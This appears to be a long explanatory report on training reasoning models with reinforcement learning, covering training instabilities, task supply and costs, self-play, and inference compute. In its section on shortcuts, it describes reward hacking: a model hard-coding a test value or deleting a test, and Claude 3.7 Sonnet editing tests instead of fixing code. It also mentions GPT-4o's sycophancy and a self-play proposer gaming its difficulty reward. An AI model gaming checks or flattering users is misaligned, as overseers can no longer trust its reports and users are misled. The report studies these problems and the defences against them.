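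### What breaks in long runs

One common failure is loss of variety, known as entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are. Researchers can estimate it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token it wrote. RL tends to lower entropy because it keeps making successful choices more probable. If entropy falls too far, the rollouts in a group become nearly identical, so they are all right or all wrong, and learning stops.

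Clipping contributes to the collapse. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the model writes new rollouts, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. The model therefore picks up useful but unlikely ideas more slowly than it reinforces its habits. The usual fix is to raise the upper limit and leave the lower one unchanged, as *AgentMath* did and as Khatri and colleagues did in their starting recipe. Microsoft AI found that the upper limit needs careful tuning, because entropy explodes if it is too high.

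A second problem comes from running two copies of the model. One copy generates rollouts with software built for speed, and the other calculates updates with different software. Even when their parameters are identical, small differences in rounding give the two copies slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the ratio ρ is not exactly 1, as it should be. Khatri and colleagues had both copies compute their last layer at higher numerical precision. In their tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the level at which performance was projected to flatten out from 52% of held-out mathematics problems to 61%. Wei and colleagues ignored any token whose ratio fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5.

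Some rollouts are far longer than others, and if the whole system waits for the slowest to finish, expensive processors sit idle. Developers therefore let the two copies run at the same time, so some rollouts come from an outdated version of the model. In one such arrangement, PipelineRL, the copy that writes rollouts receives new parameters as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of a rollout, and continues with them. Khatri and colleagues found that PipelineRL reached about the same final level as the older method of writing a large batch and then training on it, but with much less compute. It worked best when they let the training copy get at most eight steps ahead.

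The most outdated rollouts are usually the longest, and the longest usually come from the hardest problems. So the delay most affects the problems the model can learn the most from.

### MAI-Thinking-1, a recipe from 2026

Microsoft AI published an unusually full account of how it dealt with these problems in MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model trained from MAI-Base-1. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI started RL from a version that had never trained on reasoning traces, meaning chains of thought from an existing reasoning model. It also tried to keep AI-written text out of pretraining. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore a stricter test than DeepSeek-R1-Zero of whether RL can produce long reasoning without a model to copy, though its training text included a great deal of human mathematics and code.

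The company trained three specialist models separately. One covered mathematics, science and competitive programming, one covered software engineering and tool use, and one covered helpfulness and safety. The first had the longest training run, on more than 5 million problems with checkable answers.

For each problem, the model first wrote 16 rollouts. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% were right, the program dropped the problem, which saved most of the computation that would have gone to problems that were too hard or too easy. Otherwise the model wrote the full group of 128, and the program kept the group only if between 10% and 80% of its rollouts were right (13 to 102 of them). This range favours hard problems, since it includes some that the model usually fails but excludes those it nearly always solves.

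The limit on output length started at 8,000 tokens and doubled in stages to 128,000. A weak model rarely benefits from very long reasoning, so a low limit early on saves compute. A penalty for length also applied until the last stage:

penalty = 0.25 × (share of the group that was right) × (length / maximum length)

A rollout half the maximum length lost 0.1 from its reward if the model solved the problem 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 if it solved the problem 10% of the time. This encouraged short rollouts on easy problems while leaving room for long ones on hard problems. Another part of the reward discouraged mixing languages in the chain of thought. Mixed-language passages had tended to appear when the two copies of the model disagreed most, and they made training unstable.

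The company adjusted the upper clipping limit automatically to prevent entropy collapse. It chose a target entropy of 0.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 74% for each token the model writes. The program raised the limit slightly whenever measured entropy fell below the target, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, and lowered it whenever entropy rose above the target. The limit could move between 2.5 and 5 times a token's old probability. This worked better than the older method of adding an entropy bonus to the objective.

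If a token in a bad rollout had become many times more probable since the model wrote it, the formula left its huge ratio unclipped. The resulting update was also huge, and a single such update could wreck the run. Microsoft AI capped all ratios at 50 and discarded any rollout from a version of the model more than 40 updates old.

Some runs collapsed anyway, mostly before the company had removed the numerical differences between the two copies of the model. Restoring a version saved before the collapse often failed, because the damage had entered the parameters many steps before it showed in the scores. The company instead used self-distillation, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the starting model on about a million successful rollouts from earlier in the run, and resumed RL from there.

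Microsoft AI tested which rollouts to use for this. Including rollouts from very early in training hurt performance, but using only rollouts from the final version also gave worse results once RL resumed, possibly because they were too alike. Using more problems with fewer rollouts each worked better than the reverse. Rollouts with wrong final answers were about as good to train on as correct ones, which suggests the model was learning a way of working more than particular solutions.

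The company also used self-distillation to move to better base models. Whenever one became available, the company fine-tuned it on rollouts from the old model, then continued RL from roughly where it had left off. Gains from RL can therefore be passed to a new model through training text.

The company's graphs show the science run's scores over thousands of training steps on the 2025 AIME and on a hard part of LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test. Scores drop suddenly where a run collapsed and rise again after each self-distillation, and the collapses become rarer as the software improves. Microsoft AI describes the gains as log-linear, meaning each doubling of training adds roughly the same number of points. The software specialist's scores rose in a similar way on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Its training also included science problems, which made the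 run more stable and improved its performance on software tasks. Training on software tasks neither helped nor harmed performance on single-answer science problems.

Finally, the company fine-tuned one model on rollouts from all three specialists and gave it a short last round of RL, mainly for safety and style. It had to keep some mathematics and code in that round, because reasoning otherwise got slowly worse. The finished MAI-Thinking-1 scored:

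- 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 94.5% on the 2026 AIME
- 87.7% on LiveCodeBench
- 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks

These are the company's own measurements. It removed known test questions from its training problems, and the 2026 AIME is recent enough that leaked questions are less of a worry. The company says the model is competitive with others of similar size. The model reached that level without imitating another developer's reasoning model, a shortcut that Olmo 3 Think and many other open models took.

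### When a second network helps

GRPO is a simplified version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT and most early chatbots. Both methods use the same clipping, but PPO gets its advantages from a second network, called a critic, trained alongside the model. After each token, the critic estimates the reward that the rollout will eventually get. If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over a few lines of working, those lines deserve credit, whatever happens later. Unlike GRPO, PPO can thus treat the good and bad parts of a rollout differently.

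DeepSeek gave two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is usually about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because the only reward arrives at the end of a rollout and the critic has to estimate a value for every token before it. After DeepSeek-R1, most open developers dropped the critic too.

Wei and colleagues, working at the data company Scale AI, tested whether that was wise. They carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models and the rest with small networks that control simulated machines. They varied the batch size, meaning the number of rollouts behind each update, and how far PPO relied on its critic. With the heaviest reliance, the actual final reward counted for almost nothing in the advantage of the first token of a long rollout. With the lightest, it counted for about half. The table gives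 the batch sizes at which GRPO caught up with PPO:

| Task | PPO relying heavily on its critic | PPO relying lightly on its critic |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Swinging up a pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| Running with a two-legged robot, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
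| Mathematics problems | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Computer tasks in a terminal | – | Level at 2,048 |

PPO usually did better with small batches, and GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer or more complex tasks. Wei and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

closeness ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

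B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the best closeness that any batch size can give. A critic reduces ν, but it also reduces c, because errors in its estimates push the update off course in the same way every time. A larger batch averages away noise but can't remove this consistent error. In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At a batch size of 100, PPO's closeness is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two are equal at a batch size of 1,500, and at 10,000 PPO's closeness is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95.

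Counting the critic's compute, PPO justified the extra computation on small budgets, but GRPO did as well with less compute on large ones. The language models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and each terminal result comes from a single training run. The critics also received information that the model did not, including reference answers and solutions in mathematics, which probably inflated PPO's results. However, *Learning Without Critics?*, an earlier study by De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), found a similar effect of task length. Methods without a critic did worse than PPO on classical control tasks, except short ones such as balancing a pole on a cart.

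The big developers have little reason to return to using a critic for mathematics. Microsoft AI trained on batches of up to 12,000 rollouts, far more than the 1,024 at which GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO in these tests. But on long computer tasks, one rollout can take dozens of commands and tens of thousands of tokens, so large batches need much more computing power, and the noise is also worse. If developers keep moving towards such tasks, they may well start using critics again.

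## The tasks and the scoring that the method needs

RL needs little new text but a large supply of tasks. Microsoft AI used more than 5 million problems with checkable answers for just one of its three specialist models. A task is useful only if the model can attempt it many times with little compute and a program or a judge can score every attempt reliably. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes RL as a way of producing data, in which developers use compute to generate attempts until a checker finds good ones, then train the model to predict those.

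### Checks that a program can run

The simplest check compares the model's final answer with a known one. This works well for arithmetic, though the checker has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Some questions have several right answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed a model a short program and its output and asked for an input that would produce that output. More than one input may work, so their checker runs the program on the model's answer instead of comparing the answer with a stored one.

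Questions without a stable answer do more damage. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what Python programs print. Some programs print a set, whose order can change between runs, or a decimal number that Python can display in several ways. When such programs filled the training pool, the model lost nearly all its ability at the task, even though the reward came from running the code.

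Matching also rewards lucky guesses. A random guess on a four-option question earns full reward a quarter of the time. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Patel and Kourabi (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI and chip industries, suspect that rewarding right answers reached by faulty reasoning made OpenAI's reasoning model o3 more likely to make things up.

For code, the usual check is a set of software tests. Each test runs the model's program on a chosen input and compares the result with the required one, so the model can write the program in any way that produces the required results. But tests cover only the chosen inputs, and they reveal little about how well the code is written. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy RL tasks. One researcher pointed out that many solutions may pass the tests while only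 some make good design choices. A reward based on tests alone doesn't favor the better ones.

Proof checkers are the strictest of these checks. A person or a program writes a mathematical statement in a formal language such as Lean, the model writes a proof in the same language, and the checker verifies every step and rejects the proof if any is wrong. The weak point is the translation into Lean, which can turn a true statement into one that nobody can prove. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, started with 5,000 machine-translated problems and had another model remove those it judged impossible because of translation errors, which left 3,323. Most work outside mathematics also has no formal statement to prove.

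### Partial credit and matters of judgement

On a task with dozens of steps, the model may learn very little from a single pass-or-fail score at the end, because often every attempt in a group fails. Developers can score intermediate steps instead, but someone then has to decide which steps count, and the model may learn to carry them out even when they don't lead to a correct result.

A rubric can combine both kinds of scoring. It lists criteria, some about the steps and some about the result, and another language model judges which ones an attempt meets. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) tried this at Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*. Their tasks required many calls to tools such as databases, calendars and email. One task was to count billing complaints in two periods, find the complaint resolved first and look up when a certain employee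 had last logged in.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 3,000 such tasks. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the reward was the share of essential criteria that the attempt met, so three out of five earned 0.6. They then tested the model on MCP Atlas, a set of similar tasks:

| Measure on MCP Atlas | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
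| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

Scale sells data of this kind and reported this result itself. The test also uses rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning what rubrics tend to reward. Scale argues that rewarding only complete success would have given no signal on more than 85% of attempts. That is plausible, but Scale does not report a comparison run with such a reward.

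Rubrics have spread because they extend RL to tasks that have no single right answer. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench, its test of answers to medical questions. By July 2026, most scoring procedures for RL were rubrics, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, another SemiAnalysis article (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026).

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the judge's competence limits this kind of reward. If the judge can't spot a subtle error in a contract, training can't discourage the error. But Patel and Kourabi note that a reasoning model makes a better judge than an ordinary one, so progress on checkable problems may improve the scoring of everything else.

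Learned reward models, which InstructGPT used, predict what people will prefer without any stated criteria. They suit matters of tone and style, but people don't always prefer what is good for them. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too much. Patel and Kourabi attribute this partly to RL on user preference data. A rubric's criteria are written down, so a developer can find and rewrite a faulty one.

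### When the model finds a shortcut

Suppose the task is to repair a program that calculates postage, and one test requires a price of $12 for a 3 kg parcel. The model could correct the formula, add a line that returns 12 whenever the weight is 3 kg, or delete the test. If the score depends only on whether any test fails, all three attempts score 1, although the last two are reward hacking.

If only one rollout in a group takes such a shortcut and the others attempt a real repair and fail, GRPO strongly reinforces the shortcut. The reward may then keep rising while the model gets no better at repairing programs, which wastes the compute used on those tasks.

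The habit can also carry over to real work. Patel and Kourabi report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, edited tests to make them pass instead of fixing its code, and that Anthropic's first countermeasures only partly stopped this. Shortcuts can also inflate test scores. The research organisation METR's estimates of what models can do depend on how it treats attempts in which the model cheats.

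Most fixes change the environment. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, restore the original test files before scoring, so editing them doesn't help the model. They also delete the project's version history, where the model could look up the correct code. Other developers hide some of the tests or watch training for suspicious attempts. Anthropic greatly reduced the problem in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and closer monitoring.

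Designers often learn about a loophole only when a model uses it, so they can't close every loophole in advance. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though newer models hack rewards less. One founder said that achieving this resistance takes many rounds of checking.

### Turning a code repository into training tasks

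Software engineering has an unusually good source of tasks, because programmers have published so much of their work along with the tests for it. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection, turns this record into environments:

1. The builders collect pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to a project. They started with about 450,000 from 30,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
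2. They keep a change only if it solved a reported problem, the project accepted it, the description is clear enough, it affects more than one file and it comes with new or altered tests.
3. A language model reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing it and running its tests.
4. A program installs the project in a container, a sealed-off copy of the software it needs, and runs the tests before and after the human fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, every failing test must pass after it, and the fix must not break anything that worked.

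Only 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the initial changes. In training, the model receives a description of the problem and the project as it was before the fix, and the tests score its repair. Because a program can copy the container exactly, hundreds of attempts can start from the same point.

Developers can get more tasks from the same repositories by adding bugs. SWE-smith, another public project, uses a language model to put subtle errors into working functions. It also flips conditions or removes loops automatically, reverses old changes, and combines small bugs into larger ones. It keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail.

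DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel think the leading developers use both methods, and that companies are buying failed startups just to get private code for new environments. If so, good repositories are already scarce enough that companies will pay for them.

### What tasks cost and who makes them

Office work has no equivalent of GitHub, so people have to build most of these environments from scratch. Engineers write a replica of a program such as Excel or Slack, and accountants, lawyers or doctors invent tasks for it and specify what a good result looks like. One replica can serve hundreds of tasks. Prices are mostly confidential, and the available figures are estimates from interviews and industry analysts:

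| Item | Estimated price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One decent coding task in mid-2026 | $5,000 or more | Kan and colleagues |

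Exclusive rights make a task four to five times as expensive.

These prices look less strange next to the cost of the compute. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) considers a task that the model attempts 64 times per training run, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million tokens. The compute costs $480 per run, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Spending only $100 on the task would then be a false economy, since a poor task wastes that compute.

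The three wrote this for Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, and their result depends on their assumptions. With 16 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the cost per run would be $120. They also use the price customers pay for tokens, which is probably higher than the cost of producing them. But they predicted in August 2025 that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and SemiAnalysis's estimate for July 2026 fits that prediction.

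The market has grown quickly. According to Kan and colleagues, three firms that recruit experts for AI developers, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have annual revenue of more than $1 billion. Mercor disclosed that experts worked about 2.5 million hours on its platform in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to 4,800 people working full time. Not all of this work is for RL, but RL's share seems to be rising. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that RL made up more than half of Scale AI's training work in early 2026, up from perhaps less than a quarter six months before.

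Developers still spend far less on tasks than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compare this with the about $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. Developers could afford many more tasks, so money is probably not the main constraint.

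High-quality tasks are harder to buy. Several interviewees said that experts are easy to find but hard to manage, and that contractors may secretly use a language model to do the work. One researcher complained that many replica websites have too many bugs to be useful. Tasks also need to be the right difficulty. Buyers typically want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and they may drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

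Tasks that are hard enough for the newest models take a long time to write. Kan and colleagues say that Mechanize expects engineers earning more than $400,000 a year to make one good task a week, or about $8,000 in pay per task. Experts who focus on difficulty also tend to invent tasks that nobody would meet at work. Recordings of people doing their jobs would help with this, and Meta has begun to record its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements. It has also assigned about 3,000 engineers to make tasks and environments full time.

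Dwarkesh Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics, even a skill as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. He concludes that models have improved mainly because developers keep adding data, and much less because the models learn faster.

### Work that is hard to repeat

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a domain must be "grindable" as well as reliably scored. This means that many copies of the model can attempt the same task in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that always behaves the same way. Models need a great many attempts because they learn very little from each one. Skills that they can practise this way will therefore improve quickly, and other skills will improve slowly even when success is easy to check.

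Coding meets the requirement, because a container is easy to copy. Online shopping doesn't, even though anyone can check whether the right item was ordered, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its real checkout page. Dwarkesh Patel considers this an underrated reason for the slow progress in computer use. He expects replicas of such sites to solve the problem once models can program accurate ones themselves.

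He is much less hopeful about starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The results may take months or years and depend on other people, and nobody can go back to the start to find out which decision mattered. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts had meant running a business for a month, they would add up to more than 400,000 years. Experts could write a rubric for business plans instead, but scoring a plan doesn't show whether the business would have worked.

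Developers are betting that they won't need to train models on such work directly. They hope that practice in thousands of different environments will teach general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that also work where practice is impossible. Dwarkesh Patel doubts this but accepts that only experiments can settle it. He also assumes that models will keep needing huge numbers of attempts. If a new method let them learn from a few dozen, developers could train them on many more kinds of work.

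### Tasks that models make themselves

If models could write their own tasks, the supply would depend much less on people's time. *Absolute Zero*, the best-known attempt, uses one model in two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input for it. A computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, the model must then work out a missing piece: the output, an input that gives a certain output, or the program itself from several examples of inputs and outputs. The computer checks the answer.

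The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The proposer's depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

A task the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and a task it always or never gets right earns nothing. This pushes the proposer towards tasks the solver can barely solve, so the tasks should get harder as the solver improves.

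Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for programming. Their training raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although their training tasks involved only programs.

The choice of starting model explains part of this lead. Training from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B brought the average to about 46.8. Models trained from the same starting point on human-written mathematics problems reached 46.3 with 8,500 problems and 48.6 with 57,000, so the model's own tasks were about as useful as a modest human collection. "Zero data" describes only the tasks, since the starting models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

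The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On the kinds of task used in training, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving. *Tool-R0* (2026) describes a similar pattern for models that invent their own tool-use exercises.

Longer runs showed that the proposer can hack its reward too. Bailey and colleagues had a model write and prove theorems in Lean. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty learned to write needlessly complicated statements, and more than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". These statements were suitably hard for the solver, but it learned little from them. To fix this, the researchers added a third role, the Guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver has not yet proved.

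After 200 rounds with the Guide, the model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the 3,323 theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, which had practised on those same theorems, making eight attempts at each per round. Its projected final solve rate was 7% higher than with ordinary RL on the same theorems, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than the comparison with the larger model suggests.

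Pu and colleagues found that filtering the new tasks mattered more than choosing the right reward. Their filter let a program into the training pool only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the filter, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. The filter worked even when the reward was only agreement among the solver's own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried. The solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right.

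Some later systems start from material that people have made. In the Self-play SWE-RL system, built mainly at Meta, a model breaks working code in a real repository and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The same model then, in a second role, has to repair the code. Without more specific instructions, it settled on trivial one-line bugs. Wei and colleagues got better training by telling it to remove whole pieces of code or undo past changes, and they turned its failed repairs into new bugs. Its scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training it stayed ahead of a model that started from the same point but trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests.

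The repositories still came from human programmers, and Wei and colleagues consider this essential. They argue that a model practising with only a Python interpreter can learn everything about Python, but not the much larger body of knowledge in real software. Documents can serve the same purpose as repositories. SPICE, one of the systems that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes, writes questions and reference answers from existing texts. This makes human text a raw material for RL, so a shortage of it would matter for RL too.

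Self-play works less well without an outside check. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, gave models logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and had each model judge its own solutions. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, improved from 31.0% accuracy to at most 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when training used the true answers. A version with 12 billion parameters nearly closed the gap, reaching 52.8% without the true answers and 53.6% with them. On broader reasoning tests the gains were modest, and training sometimes made the models worse.

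### Whether the supply can grow with compute

In mathematics and programming, more compute can partly meet the need for tasks and scoring, because a developer can use it to generate more problems, run more programs and check more proofs. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that under idealised assumptions the number of proved theorems could grow exponentially if the theorems are closely enough connected. Actual runs have levelled off instead. A correct task isn't always instructive, so *SWE-growth* (2026) selects generated bugs on which a stronger teacher model does better than the student.

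Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, apply the idea to pretraining itself. One model learns by RL to generate sequences that are just difficult enough for another model to learn from, and neither trains on any human text. If this worked at scale, compute could replace much of the text that developers now need, but the researchers call their work an initial proof of concept.

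For office work, the supply still depends mainly on experts. If Meta's 3,000 engineers each made one good task a week, they would produce about 150,000 a year, far fewer than the 5 million problems in Microsoft AI's longest run. Language models can speed this up. According to Kan and colleagues, a model given thousands of recordings of people doing nearly the same job can draft most of a rubric, so a person only has to review it and decide how much each criterion counts. But models can't easily take over the whole process where answers are hard to check. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that the model proposing tasks then lacks a reliable success rate for identifying those that are too easy or too hard, and it tends to drift towards familiar ones.

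A developer that multiplies its RL compute by ten can therefore probably find enough mathematics and programming tasks to use it, though the later tasks may teach the model less. For office work, the developer would need far more expert hours or would have to let the model attempt each task more often. For work whose results take months and depend on other people, more compute doesn't speed up the attempts or the scoring.

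## Reasoning longer before answering

A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, so it needs more inference compute, the computing power used to answer each question. Using more of it can improve results without any new text or tasks, but it adds to the cost of every answer, while the developer pays for training only once.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model runs the text so far through its layers once for each new token. This forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or a mathematics olympiad question. To answer 17 × 24 straight away, the model has to do both partial multiplications and the addition in a single pass. If it first writes the partial products, 340 and 68, each pass involves a simpler step, and later passes can use the results already in the text. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens gives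 the model 10,000 passes instead of one, with the same parameters.

According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), harder tasks often need more steps by their nature, and scaling up RL does not seem to make models do more steps in each pass. Models are getting better at reasoning within a single pass, but RL does not seem to be the cause.

Reasoning longer helps only if the model uses the extra length well, for example to find and fix its mistakes. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it also notices and repairs four out of five errors, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole solution 82% of the time. Because checking raises the success rate, RL makes it more common, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI reports that o1 learned through RL to correct its mistakes,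 split difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested how well a 1.5-billion-parameter model recovers from an error. The model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. At 90 points where it already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, they inserted a false statement into its chain of thought that it had made an error and that the answer was some other number. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer at once, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue reasoning, about as often as without the false statement.

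o1 also made far fewer mistakes when its training had included many examples of the steps a task required, according to *OpenAI o1 results* by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles.

### One long attempt, many attempts or a team

A developer can use inference compute for a longer chain of thought, many separate attempts at the same problem, or several agents that work together. In a longer chain, the model can build on its earlier results, but it writes one token at a time, so the user waits longer. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but the developer then needs a way to choose among them.

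The simplest way to choose is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its attempts and always makes the same mistake on the others. With three attempts, the chance that at least two are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 65%. More votes help further, but if the model is right on only 40% of its attempts, they make the result worse:

| Attempts | Vote is right if 60% of attempts are right | Vote is right if 40% of attempts are right |
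|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

If the mistakes differ from one another, the right answer can win with far fewer votes, such as 30% when no wrong answer gets more than 10%. This probably explains why voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME from 74.4% to 83.3% but its score on GPQA Diamond only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Mistakes coincide more often on GPQA because its questions have four options, while AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, voting lowered the score slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%.

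Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most software. The alternative is to score the attempts and pick the best. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93% by generating 1,000 attempts per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. It also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI chose the submissions using tests and a learned score, and the model earned 213 points. Random choice would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362 points, above the gold medal threshold. Its attempts therefore included many good solutions that the selection method couldn't reliably find.

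Making many attempts at each problem can be very expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles with six attempts per puzzle, which together cost about $27. A second test used 1,024 attempts per puzzle and 172 times as much compute, which would cost about $4,600 per puzzle at the same rate.

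Several agents can work together on an answer. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, has a Contemplating mode in which, according to *Life After Llama*, several agents propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that this mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Meta also found that, for a similar waiting time, several agents did better than one agent thinking for longer. But several agents working at once write more tokens in that time than one agent does, so the comparison doesn't show that using several agents makes better use of compute.

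### o1's two curves

OpenAI announced o1 with two graphs of its accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to answer. Both used a logarithmic scale for compute, and in both the points rose roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI, following readings by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the gains at:

- from about 33% to about 66% for a hundredfold increase in RL compute
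- from about 20% to about 80% for a hundredfold increase in inference compute

That is about 5 points per doubling of RL compute and 9 points per doubling of inference compute. These are rough estimates from a few data points, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

The second curve was important because it showed steady gains from inference compute over a wide range. But a straight line on a logarithmic scale means each further gain of the same size takes more compute than the last. Going from one unit of compute to two adds about 9 points, and so does going from 32 to 64.

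### How far longer reasoning still helps

Longer reasoning still improves the results of recent models, with diminishing returns. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at five levels of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives its scores on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Minutes per task |
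|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 |

Raising effort from low to medium adds nine points and three and a half minutes, while raising it from extra high to maximum adds two points and doubles the time. Scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* typically level off in the same way when models spend more time reasoning.

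More reasoning can save money when a model has to act as well as think. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the model must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, in a run that cost $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% for $26,098, presumably because it wasted fewer moves. But at low effort it scored 17.5%, half of what it scored with no reasoning. These runs used ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With other software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored above 96% at every effort level. How much of its earlier reasoning a model retains may therefore matter more than how long it reasons at each move.

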